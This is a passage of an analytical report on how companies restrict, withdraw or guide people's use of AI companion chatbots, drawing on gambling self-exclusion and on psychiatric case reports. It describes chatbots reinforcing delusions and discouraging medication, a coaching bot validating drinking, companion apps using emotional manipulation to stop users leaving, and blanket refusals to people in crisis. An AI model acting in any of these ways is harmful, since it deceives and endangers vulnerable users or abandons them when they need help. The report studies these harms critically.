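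For minors, removing sexual role-play is the easiest restriction to justify, because it doesn't require diagnosing the user. The benefits of restriction are least certain for emotionally dependent adults. A less romantic or less personal chatbot might loosen their attachment over time, but they are also the users most likely to experience the change as a bereavement. A company should give them notice and let them go back to the old version for a while, unless that version is dangerous.

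Users have found several ways round restrictions:

- **Rewording.** After Replika's update, some people shared tricks for getting past the filter.
- **Rebuilding the companion.** *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, found users trying to transfer their companions to other models, sometimes successfully.
- **Borrowing an adult's identity.** Chinese apps can require a phone number or ID number, but children can register with an adult's.
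- **Staying in an old conversation.** In ChatGPT, a change to the sensitive-content setting sometimes applies only to new conversations, while existing ones keep their previous behaviour.
- **Moving elsewhere.** Just Security notes that smaller Chinese apps kept running after the largest platforms removed their personas.

The most attached users have the strongest reasons to switch to other products, so a restriction may affect casual users more than the people it is meant for. Switching can also help. Allan Brooks stopped believing what ChatGPT had told him with the help of a second chatbot, Gemini. The effect depends on whether the new product is safer than the old one, and a company can't tell this from its own usage figures alone.

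## Lockouts and withdrawn services

A lockout is the nearest thing to enforced abstinence from a chatbot. Some people ask for one because they don't trust themselves to stop. Others lose access because a company has banned their age group, retired the model they liked or gone out of business. Decent evidence exists on people who lock themselves out of gambling, but most of the chatbot evidence concerns people who didn't choose to lose access.

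### Gambling self-exclusion

Self-exclusion is a person's own binding request to be refused a service. In Britain, someone who wants to stop gambling online can join GAMSTOP, a free national register. They enter their name, date of birth and contact details and choose to be excluded for six months, one year or five years. Every online gambling company with a British licence must check its customers against the register and turn away anyone on it. The person cannot cancel early, and when the period ends they stay excluded until they ask to come off the register and wait another 24 hours.

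Sweden's self-exclusion register, Spelpaus, opened in 2019 and covers physical casinos as well as websites. A shared register is much better than asking each company separately, because without one, a gambler who has left one site can join another in minutes.

Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020), in *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, surveyed Swedish online gamblers and found that more than a third of those who had joined the national self-exclusion register had gambled anyway. Foreign sites without a Swedish licence don't check the register.

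Some people also got around an older American scheme. Nelson, Kleschinsky and colleagues (2010), in *One Decade of Self Exclusion*, interviewed 113 people who had banned themselves from Missouri's casinos four to ten years earlier. Half of those who tried to get back in succeeded. Even so, most of the 113 were gambling less and had fewer gambling problems than when they enrolled. Nelson and colleagues concluded that signing up probably helped more than the enforcement did.

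That may overstate how well the scheme works. People tend to sign up when their gambling is at its worst, so many would have improved anyway, and those doing badly years later may have been harder to find or less willing to talk. People who also had treatment or joined a self-help group did better, perhaps because of the extra help or because they were more determined.

*Effectiveness of At-Risk Gamblers' Temporary Self-Exclusion From Internet Gambling Sites* (Caillon et al., 2019), a small randomised trial, was less encouraging. Researchers assigned 60 online gamblers either to exclude themselves from their favourite sites for seven days or to carry on. The two groups did not differ significantly in the time or money they spent gambling two weeks or two months later, though at two months the excluded group reported less desire to gamble and felt more able to stop. But a week is very short,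 and the participants were assigned to exclude themselves, whereas people who join a self-exclusion register have decided to stop. Self-exclusion probably helps some of those people, but nobody has shown how much of their improvement it causes.

### Consent to a lockout

Most chatbot users have nothing comparable. They can delete an account but can usually open a new one the same evening, like the Reddit user who kept deleting and reinstalling the app. A company could easily let users block themselves for a fixed period, during which it would refuse to reopen the account. No shared register for chatbots appears to exist. Running one would require verifying people's identities and keeping an extremely sensitive list of people who believe they are dependent on a chatbot.

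Self-exclusion is ethically appealing because the person decides while calm what should happen if their resolve weakens. When they later demand to be let back in, the company can refuse without overriding them, because it is following their own instruction. For this to count as consent, they need to know beforehand how long the lockout lasts, whether they can end it early and what happens to their conversations.

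Gambling has no real equivalent to the conversation history a user builds with an AI companion. Someone who wants a month away may never sign up for a lockout if it would delete two years of conversations, while someone who wants to leave for good may prefer deletion because a saved companion would tempt them to return. A company should ask each person whether to keep or delete the history. It could also offer a narrower lockout that blocks companionship but still allows help with work and study.

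Advance consent could be particularly useful to people who have had mania, because they may not recognise an episode once it has begun. Psychiatry has a similar idea, the self-binding directive, in which a patient states while well how they want to be treated if they become ill, even if they object at the time. In a survey of 565 people with bipolar disorder in Britain, 82% endorsed such directives (Gergel et al., 2021). A user could similarly instruct a chatbot to stop replying overnight if their messages suddenly multiplied. The survey was about psychiatric treatment, though, and people might feel differently about giving this power to a technology company.

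Accepting a company's terms of service is a much weaker form of agreement. The terms may allow the company to close any account, but a user who clicked "accept" two years ago was not deciding how to handle a future crisis. A company that imposes a lockout therefore needs some other justification, such as the danger of the product or the user's age.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

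Character.AI is an app on which people talk to fictional characters, many of them created by other users. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, reports that the company first limited them to two hours a day and reduced the limit over the following weeks. It planned to let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with the characters instead.

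The company said it was responding partly to questions from regulators. It also faced several lawsuits, the best known of which concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide minutes after interacting with one of its chatbots. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step". But she objected that the company had not addressed the psychological impact of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent, or the features that made people of all ages dependent.

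Character.AI's shrinking cap tapered use to zero in four weeks, which was kinder than Replika's overnight removal of erotic role-play but poorly suited to the people who most needed a taper. A clinician who tapers a patient off a drug starts from that patient's usual dose, whereas Character.AI gave everyone the same cap. A teenager who chatted for six hours a day would have lost four of them immediately, while one who chatted for twenty minutes would have noticed nothing until near the end. Cutting each teenager's own use by a fixed proportion every week would have been gentler.

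Character.AI does not appear to have published anything on how these teenagers fared. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed discussions of lost companions in five Reddit communities and found that losing access was highly distressing for some users. How people coped depended partly on whom they held responsible and whether they thought the loss was final. A user who expects a companion to return may spend weeks waiting for it, so the paper recommends an unambiguous ending. According to the paper, no major platform had designed one.

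Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is now selling its platform. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder, at just over $32 million. Adults are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but no under-18 accounts will transfer to the buyer. A court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

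The sale will probably be a second lockout for teenagers who stayed for the stories and videos. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that more than 2.1 million of the platform's 21 million American accounts belong to minors.

The sale also exposes two weaknesses in safety measures that depend on one company. Character.AI had given risk scores to users it flagged, and the 42 attorneys general who opposed the original terms said those scores were to be sold along with the users' private chats. Software meant to identify vulnerable people had therefore produced a list of them that could be sold to an outsider. The second weakness is that the ban is only company policy. In an earlier filing, described in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states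 warned that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. The buyer has made a general commitment to high safety standards. California's Adam's Law will cap minors' time from July 2027, regardless of who owns the platform.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o without warning. Many users protested that they had lost a friend or companion, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's user numbers, that could be several hundred thousand people.

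Huiqian Lai (2026) studied the #Keep4o protest movement. Some protesters had built their work around GPT-4o, and others saw it as a companion that no other model could replace. An important part of their complaint was that they had been denied a choice. OpenAI addressed that complaint directly by restoring the model, but this also gave attached users six more months for their attachment to grow.

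GPT-4o's flattery and weaker crisis detection were reasonable safety grounds for retiring it. But OpenAI first removed it as part of an ordinary product launch and did not give safety as the reason, so users who loved the model had little reason to see the removal as protection. When a company lets people form attachments to a product for a year or more, later safety fixes hurt them more and are harder to carry out.

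Users had two weeks' notice of the second removal, but comparing the two reactions would not be a fair test of whether notice helps. Those still using GPT-4o in February had already lost it once and knew that it might go again. They were also presumably more attached to it than the average user in August.

### China's Interim Measures

China's rules on humanlike AI services led to a much larger withdrawal, although they did not require it. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of speaking and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Customer service bots, question-answering tools and work assistants are exempt if they don't involve sustained emotional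 interaction.

Just Security describes the main duties of the companies:

- They must not cater to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or damages real relationships, or use emotional manipulation to push people into decisions against their own interests.
- They must warn users who show signs of overdependence, in addition to giving everyone the two-hour break reminder.
- If they detect a real crisis, such as suicidal intent, they must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
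- They must complete a safety assessment when they launch a service, and again when it passes a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. App stores have to check that a company has filed its assessment before they list the app.

The ban on virtual partners and relatives applies only to minors. Adults may still have them, provided that companies do not design them to make users dependent. Yet Doubao and Qwen shut down user-built personas for everyone on 15 July, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million. Millions of these users had built relationships with personas.

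Just Security attributes this partly to vague drafting. The Measures don't clearly define "sustained emotional interaction", so companies must judge where it begins. For a company whose main business is a general assistant, removing every persona was a much quicker way to lower legal risk than separating harmless companions from harmful ones. Adults therefore lost companions that the rules allowed.

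Users got about ten days' notice, although the companies had known the rules for three months. On the social platform Rednote, some people mourned personas that they had trained over years to talk like a dead relative or partner. Others were angry about losing a companion they had come to see as a lover after two years of daily conversation. Some parents were relieved because their small children had been using companions heavily. These are individual posts, and nobody seems to have measured how common each reaction was.

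### Distress after 19 disruptions

A single case can't show how harmful withdrawals usually are, or what makes some worse than others. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended people's relationships with an AI. Eleven were complete withdrawals of a service, character or model, and the rest included caps on use and new safety filters. Safety or legal pressure led to half of the 30 events, and commercial trouble led to eleven.

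They rated each event on four risks, using only facts that a company could know in advance:

| Risk | Question | Events with the risk, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | Did users lose a feature that supported the relationship? | 22 |
| Vulnerable users | Did the change directly affect a group such as children or people with a mental illness? | 9 |
| Poor communication | Did the company fail to explain the change adequately beforehand? | 20 |
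| No transition support | Did it offer nothing practical, such as exported chats, temporary access to the old version or a farewell conversation? | 22 |

Nineteen of the events had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit to analyze. The study covered 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 communities devoted to the products, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. Software estimated the share of each day's posts that sounded anxious, stressed, depressed, lonely or suicidal, and scored the language of grief. A statistical model then used the earlier trend and three unaffected communities (about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa) to project what would have happened without the event, for comparison with what people actually wrote.

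| Type of expression | Immediate change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stressed | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

The interval for suicidal expression includes zero, so the data are compatible with no increase. Do and colleagues still count it as a finding because their method estimates how likely an effect is to have the wrong sign, and an increase was much more likely than a decrease. This result is a reason for concern, but it is weaker than the result for anxiety. The changes are also relative. If one post in 100 had sounded suicidal before an event, an 11.5% rise in the odds would make it about 1.1 in 100.

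Differences between events were larger than these averages, and the next table gives the three clearest. Each figure compares the immediate change in events with a given risk to the change in those without it, holding the other three risks constant.

| Risk | Type of expression | Extra increase in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | Suicidal | 45.6% | 10% to 91% |
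| Relational discontinuity | Lonely | 35.2% | 3% to 77% |
| No transition support | Lonely | 49.2% | 7% to 108% |

Losing a relationship-supporting feature was also linked to more stress and depression, though those intervals include zero and are wide, as expected with 19 events. The results still suggest that a company should consider which part of the relationship it is about to remove, and that keeping the app running does little to help users if that part is gone. Both Replika and the safety routing in ChatGPT count as cases of relational discontinuity for this reason.

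Some of the distress faded within the two weeks. After events that disrupted the relationship, the odds of anxious posts fell by about 2.5% a day relative to other events. The extra loneliness after events without transition support fell by 3.8% a day, and at that rate it would disappear in about ten days. However, without transition support, the language of grief became more emotionally intense over time, and where communication was poor, depressed expression tended to rise. The intervals for both increases include zero.

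Posts can't establish a diagnosis, and the people posting in a community change over time. As after Replika's change, unhappy users may have posted more, which would raise the share of unhappy posts even if nobody's health had changed. Software trained on forums about suicide could also misclassify a post by someone who writes that they can't live without their companion. The researchers mostly included events that had provoked visible complaints, so the average may exaggerate what happens after a typical update.

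The study could also understate distress, because the people most seriously affected may stop posting. It found no clear sign that events affecting vulnerable groups were worse, but very few of the 19 events could have shown such a difference. The finding is therefore not evidence that children cope as well as adults.

More importantly, two weeks is too short to judge a lockout. Smokers feel awful in the first two weeks after they quit, but that doesn't mean they should have kept smoking. If some of these users were lonelier for ten days and then saw more of their friends for a year, the lockout did them good. Do and colleagues show that sudden withdrawals cause short-term harm, particularly to people's relationships with a companion, but not whether they have any later benefit.

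### Advance warning and practical help

A company can make a change less of a shock by warning users first. *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that ended people's immersive interactions with an AI either suddenly or after a warning. The warning reduced feelings of loss by 1.55 standard deviations among people with a strong sense of connection to the AI and by 0.81 among the others. Psychologists usually call an effect above 0.8 large. The warning also had no negative commercial impact, so a company can't easily argue that giving one would lose it money.

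The result probably overstates how much notice helps someone who has had a companion for years. Losing an AI in an experiment is a small loss, and a warning may remove most of the surprise. Someone given ten days' notice that a long relationship will end may be less shocked but grieve just as much.

The Reddit study did not find that adequate communication reduced the immediate distress. That doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, because the analysis used a single start date for each event. If a company announces a shutdown a week ahead, users may be most upset at the announcement, and some of their distress would then fall in the baseline period before the event.

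Practical support was more clearly linked to lower distress, and notice without it can leave people with nothing to do but wait. Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023, gave users about a week's notice but no way to keep anything. Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi, let users export their conversations. When the maker of Moxie, a robot companion for children aged five to ten, ran out of money, it supported OpenMoxie, a project to keep the robot's basic functions working.

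The right support depends on why the service is ending. A company that closes for lack of money can reasonably help users move their companion to another service. A company that removes a chatbot because it reinforces delusions should not give users a file that lets them rebuild it, but could still offer a readable copy of their conversations, a chance to say goodbye and the name of someone to talk to.

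### Whether to ban minors altogether

The best argument for banning a whole age group is that no company can reliably identify the children who are in danger. An age rule avoids the missed cases, false alarms and privacy intrusions that come with trying to detect those children, though companies still have to work out who is a child. It also protects children before they become attached to a chatbot, whereas most other responses begin after something has gone wrong.

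There is some reason to worry about attachment in this age group. Just Security cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over a fifth tended to rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share preferred chatting only with AI to chatting with real people. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that adolescents need practice at disagreement and compromise, and that they can avoid it with a companion that always responds warmly. A survey can't show that chatbots caused these preferences, but if legislators wait for proof, this generation may have grown up before they act.

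The main objection to a ban is that it takes away something that helps some children cope. In the posts studied by Namvarpour and colleagues, young people said companions gave them comfort and helped them explore their identity and rehearse difficult conversations. A study in *JAMA*, also cited by Just Security, found that almost one in five American adolescents and young adults had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 91.7% of those users found it helpful. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* compares suddenly losing such support to being abandoned by a therapist. Ni and Yang make a similar comparison for abrupt refusals.

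A user's feeling that a chatbot helped is weak evidence that it did. The attorneys general say that Character.AI's users discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists and physicians. This allegation supports the ban, because the characters had no training and the company had an incentive to keep children talking. It also supports the objection to the ban, because a child who confides in a fake therapist needs a real one and may not have one.

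Much of this disagreement goes away if companies treat new and existing users differently. A fifteen-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for a year could lose a great deal when an app locks them out, while one who has never had an AI companion loses very little by being refused an account. A company could close its companions to new minors at once and give those already using them a taper based on their own use, a final conversation and help finding a person to talk to. It should offer the taper only if the product is safe enough to use for a few more weeks, and it must stop the conversations the same day if a chatbot is encouraging a child to hurt themselves.

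The objection is strongest for children in suicidal crisis, because a ban that takes effect on a fixed date will cut some of them off during that crisis. Companies that impose such a ban should first check which users have shown signs of recent suicidal thoughts and arrange for a person to contact them, instead of leaving them with a notice that chat is no longer available.

### Where people go after a lockout

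Some people who lose an AI companion look for another. Jaime Banks (2024) collected written accounts from 58 Soulmate users around the time the app closed. Most experienced the closure as a real loss, often describing it as a death, and they tried to preserve the relationship by recreating their companion on a different platform. The respondents were probably unusually attached, so the study doesn't establish how common such moves are.

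In China, ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its companion app, Maoxiang. That may have spared some adults a painful loss, but it also moved people from a general assistant with a companion feature to a product built around companions. Just Security warns that other users may move to the smaller apps that are slowest to comply with the rules.

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many of Character.AI's teenage users switched to another chatbot. But the Reddit posts by teenagers who cut down or stopped after the restrictions suggest that a lockout doesn't send every user to another chatbot.

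A ban can increase total harm even if only some users move to another product, provided that product is harmful enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban affects 100 teenagers, of whom 40 move to another app and 60 stop. If the other app is twice as harmful, the 40 suffer as much harm as 80 would have on the original, so the ban still reduces the total. If it is three times as harmful, they suffer as much as 120 would have, so the ban increases it. This calculation leaves out the distress of the lockout and any comfort the 60 lose.

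Fewer people will find an alternative when a ban covers the whole market than when one company imposes it, which is also why a national gambling register works better than a single casino's list. But the apps that remain outside a market-wide ban are likely to have the fewest safeguards, so people who do find one may be at greater risk than before.

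## Guided continued use

Guided continued use lets a person keep using a chatbot, but it changes the assistant's replies and follows a plan that the user has agreed to, usually with another person's help. These changes matter because someone who keeps talking to the same chatbot in the same way can keep getting worse. Psychiatrists have begun to publish cases in which they tried something like this, but no company appears to offer a full version.

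### What the assistant and other people do

Suppose a man believes his neighbours are spying on him and stays up every night going over the evidence with a chatbot. The chatbot has to stop agreeing with him. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, recommend replies that acknowledge a person's emotions without endorsing an improbable belief. The chatbot could write that it must be exhausting to feel watched at home, offer a brief calming exercise, and encourage him to call someone he trusts.

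The chatbot should then turn to a harm he can recognise. He may not accept that the neighbours are harmless, but he can probably agree that he slept three hours last night and feels dreadful. He and the chatbot can work on his sleep without settling the argument about spies. The chatbot shouldn't hide its view, though. Carlbring and Andersson point out that psychological treatment combines support with gentle confrontation. If he asks directly whether the neighbours are spies, the chatbot should say that it has seen no good evidence that they are and mention other explanations.

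The plan also needs limits. He might keep using the chatbot for work emails but agree not to discuss the neighbours with it. If he spends three hours a night on it, cutting his time by a quarter each week would bring him under an hour after four weeks. Treuer and Incze suggest gradual reduction, as for other behavioural addictions, but nobody seems to have tested a schedule for chatbots. He would also need to work out which situations make him go over his limit, as drinkers do in self-control training.

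Clinicians and families do much of the work in guided continued use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) advises clinicians to combine limits on chatbot use with better sleep, less substance use and more human support. It also recommends that families learn early warning signs, such as social withdrawal and changes of mood. A chatbot can't see that a user has stopped eating with their family, or keep them company in the hours freed by tapering their use.

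### The patient who confided in "Noah"

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) gives the fullest published example. The patient, a 19-year-old man with a history of social anxiety, believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed daily tablets of paliperidone, an antipsychotic. After six weeks he had improved very little, and his parents noticed that he was becoming more secretive.

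A peer-support worker who had won his trust learned that he was spending several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah, which he described as "the only person that understands me". When he raised concerns about his medication, the chatbot repeatedly supported his belief that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses, which might explain why the tablets did not seem to be working.

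With his agreement and his parents', the team replaced the tablets with a long-acting injection, which became monthly after two starting doses. They didn't debate whether Noah was right. They asked about his relationship with it and told him they were worried that its advice had put his health at risk. In four weekly sessions of 45 minutes, they explained that chatbots are not clinicians and tend to agree with their users. Together they then drew up a plan:

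- He would delete his chat history and switch off the chatbot's memory.
- He would use it only for brief tasks, with somebody supervising.
- His main support would come from a group for people with social anxiety, which met in person.

Over about three months, he held his delusions less firmly, went to more group meetings and used the chatbot less. He also said he was disappointed that it had misled him about his medication.

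The outcome was good, but the chatbot plan may have had little to do with it. The injection is the simplest explanation, because it ensured that he received a drug he had been skipping. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas report that his stability closely followed his acceptance of the injections. The peer group and weekly sessions could also have helped, and he may have used the chatbot less because he was getting better. Because he received all the interventions at once, this single case can't show which of them worked.

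The injection was itself a form of harm reduction, because it left him with no tablets to skip if the chatbot kept telling him to. Like the pub glasses that crumble when they break, it made the dangerous behaviour less harmful without relying on anyone to stop it.

His consent matters as well. Deleting the history and switching off memory removed what made Noah a particular companion, much as Replika's update did to its users' AI partners. But he helped choose the change, knew the reason for it and had a group of people to go to. He might have stopped trusting the team if they had ordered him to give up Noah, though they did not try this.

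### A relapse with several possible causes

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes what seems to be the strongest case evidence against continued use. A 26-year-old medical professional started using ChatGPT after 36 hours without sleep. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a stimulant, but no history of psychosis. Over another sleepless night she became convinced that her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. She spent a week in hospital, where her delusions resolved on an antipsychotic.

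She then went back to ChatGPT, and three months later she was in hospital again with delusions about her brother. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises this as a recurrence with continued AI use after she stopped her medication. That is accurate, but it leaves out that her psychiatrist had also restarted the stimulant and that she had just lost sleep while travelling by air. Any of these could have contributed to the relapse. Pierre and colleagues add that the second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. By then she was using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

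Her return to ChatGPT was not guided either. She named it Alfred, told it to act as her therapist and had long conversations with it about a relationship, apparently without any agreed limits. Her case is a good reason not to let someone drift back into heavy use after psychosis, but it offers little evidence about supervised use. After her second hospital stay, she planned to use ChatGPT only for work, which is closer to what the 19-year-old's team arranged.

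Her case also casts doubt on how much education can do. She had worked with language models and understood them well, but this didn't protect her when she was grieving and short of sleep. Pierre and colleagues nevertheless suggest studying better "AI literacy" as a form of prevention. Jutla objects in a reply titled *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*. Warnings during conversations may not change much either. In the two-week study in *Safety Nudges*, people's ratings of how correct chatbots are fell from 4.07 in the first week to 3.87 in the second, but their overall trust in chatbots did not change significantly.

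### When clinicians chose a temporary ban

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose team decided against continued chatbot use. He had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in six nights. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as sleeping and not leaving his job without a plan. But it also told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness", played down the possibility that he was manic, and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic he had been offered in the emergency department.

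Doctors detained him under mental health law, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Shah and Morrin acknowledge that this limited his legal right to receive information, but they consider the ban proportionate because he lacked the capacity to decide about chatbot use, the ban was temporary, and the team kept it under review. Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had diminished. The restriction continued with his consent after he returned home, and he later reported using chatbots less.

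The drugs were the more likely cause of his illness, and their effects fading would explain much of his recovery. His case therefore can't show that the ban worked, just as the 19-year-old's can't show that supervised use did. The two teams' choices are still compatible. A person can agree to limited use if they are able to discuss a plan, but may need a complete break first if they are too ill to do so. A short period of abstinence can also be the first stage of a moderation plan.

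### Instructions written in advance

Someone who has recovered from psychosis can help decide what a chatbot should do if they become ill again. *Delusions by design?* proposes personal instructions for the AI, regular check-ins and advance statements of the person's wishes. According to MindSite News' *AI Fuels Psychosis. Here's How Therapists Can Help Clients Protect Themselves* (2025), such a "digital safety plan" could record the themes of earlier delusions, the person's warning signs, and their permission for the AI to intervene gently if the pattern returns. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) adds that the patient could write the instructions.

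For example, the woman in Pierre's case might instruct ChatGPT not to speculate about contacting her brother, and to suggest calling her psychiatrist if she mentions her brother after a sleepless night. As with self-exclusion from gambling, she would be deciding while well. These instructions would also give the chatbot something specific to look for, which is much easier than detecting psychosis in a stranger.

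The instructions would not protect her if she deleted them or opened another account once she was ill. A company could require a day's delay before any change, or let her name a relative who must agree to it. The instructions would also contain a description of her delusions, which would be safer stored on her own device or with her clinic than with the company.

### The argument against refusing people in crisis

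A chatbot can't guide someone if it ends the conversation when they mention suicide. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that this denies people help when they most need it. Some major chatbots, they write, readily answer a question about how to feel less sad but respond to one about how to die painlessly with a refusal or a standard helpline number. They attribute this to companies' fear of liability. A teenager talking about distress for the first time may take the standard message as a dismissal and not try again.

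The proposed alternative comes from programmes that train teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians to help someone in crisis until a professional can take over. A chatbot in this role would ask directly how much danger the person is in and keep talking while it looks for help they would accept. It could help them write a safety plan or practise a call to a crisis line. It would also be open about its limits and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the person objected.

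This is more persuasive than a general case against refusals, because a chatbot can refuse to describe a method of suicide and still keep talking with the person who asked. Whether the rest of the conversation would help is still disputed. Kaveladze and colleagues cite a survey in which most people who had used a chatbot in a crisis wanted as much help from it as possible and worried less about harm. But these people had chosen to use a chatbot, and people in a crisis may not be the best judges of its risks. The paper contains no trial comparing continued conversation with a referral.

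During at least part of the paper's preparation, half of its 14 authors worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot. The paper discloses this, and the affiliation doesn't make its argument wrong. But the paper also suggests protecting companies from liability if they follow agreed guidelines for crisis support, which would clearly benefit Microsoft. Such protection would be reasonable only if following the guidelines were known to keep people safe.

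### A coaching chatbot and the "empathy trap"

The case for staying in the conversation depends on the chatbot saying something helpful. In *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Glow, a chatbot for people at risk of HIV and substance use. Glow teaches skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle with impulses and strong emotions. One part of the chatbot asks what led up to a recent episode of drug use or drinking, and the other suggests skills that might have interrupted it.

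The testers were 28 clients of a Los Angeles health organisation and six of its staff. Each chose a behaviour to work on, and an AI tool helped them write remarks that might provoke a harmful reply. They then included these remarks in a session with Glow. A researcher, supervised by a clinician, judged the replies.

| Part of Glow | Risky remarks | Handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what led to the behaviour | 18 | 8 (44%) |
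| Suggests skills | 21 | 19 (90%) |
| Total as reported | 37 | 27 (73%) |

(The first two rows add up to 39 remarks, not 37. With 39, the overall figure would be 69%.)

Wang and colleagues call the most common problem an "empathy trap". One tester asked whether it was reasonable to keep drinking until the anxiety went away, and Glow replied that the thought "makes sense when you're feeling anxious". Another said they smoked nearly all day to keep functioning, and Glow replied that this made total sense. A therapist would accept the anxiety as real without approving of the drinking, but Glow validated both. Its language was mild and kind, so a filter for signs of a crisis would probably miss it.

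The second part did much better. Wang and colleagues credit the extra context from what the person had already reported, but the two parts also had different tasks, so the cause is uncertain. When a tester asked why they shouldn't keep using a drug that took the edge off, Glow reminded them that, by their own account, the bad feelings had come back stronger afterwards. This is a good example of naming a concrete harm without arguing. The second part failed twice, both times by encouraging the behaviour. In one case it suggested mindful drinking to someone who may have needed more structured help to cut down or stop. A chatbot will struggle to support a person's goal without a record of whether that goal is moderation or abstinence.

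A 73% success rate is also worse than it sounds for someone who uses the chatbot often. If each risky remark had an independent 73% chance of a good reply, a person who made five would have about a 21% chance of getting a good reply to all of them. Ordinary users would probably make fewer such remarks than people trying to cause failures, but the remarks that led to failures were things a person in recovery might say.

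The study excluded people with active suicidal intent or psychosis, so it can't show how Glow would respond to them. It does show that clinical instructions and good intentions are not enough to make continued conversation safe. Kaveladze and colleagues are right that refusal can harm users, but a company that removes refusals before its chatbot can avoid the empathy trap may harm them in a different way.

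### Goodbyes and the commercial conflict of interest

A chatbot company that offers harm reduction usually earns money when people keep using its product, through subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, whereas the public health workers who ran needle exchanges did not sell heroin. The company can therefore call an unchanged product "harm reduction", add a helpline number and argue that its users would otherwise move to something worse. Because this is sometimes true, the argument is an especially convenient excuse for doing nothing.

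*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* gives evidence of what can happen when a user's wish to leave conflicts with the company's interest. Julian De Freitas and colleagues used GPT-4o to play the user in 1,200 short conversations with six companion apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and two people judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative.

| App | Share of 200 goodbyes that met an emotional appeal |
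|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37%. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or claimed to exist only for them. Others hinted at something interesting the user would miss, and some role-played grabbing the user's arm. Flourish, the exception, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and it had no paid extras at the time. Its results show that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay, but one app can't prove that the business model causes the difference. The audit also doesn't show whether anybody designed the other apps' replies on purpose.

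In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative ones. All five manipulative farewells kept people talking longer. The most effective was a message saying the companion had one more thing to say before they left. People who got it stayed for 98 seconds on average and sent 3.6 more messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.2 messages after a polite farewell. They stayed out of curiosity, while other tactics worked partly by making people angry, and enjoyment did not explain the effect.

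An extra minute or so is trivial for most people, and the participants were paid and had no attachment to the companion. The delay would matter more to someone trying to follow a taper, who has to end the conversation every night. Many participants answered the manipulative messages politely, and some tried to reassure the companion while repeating that they had to leave.

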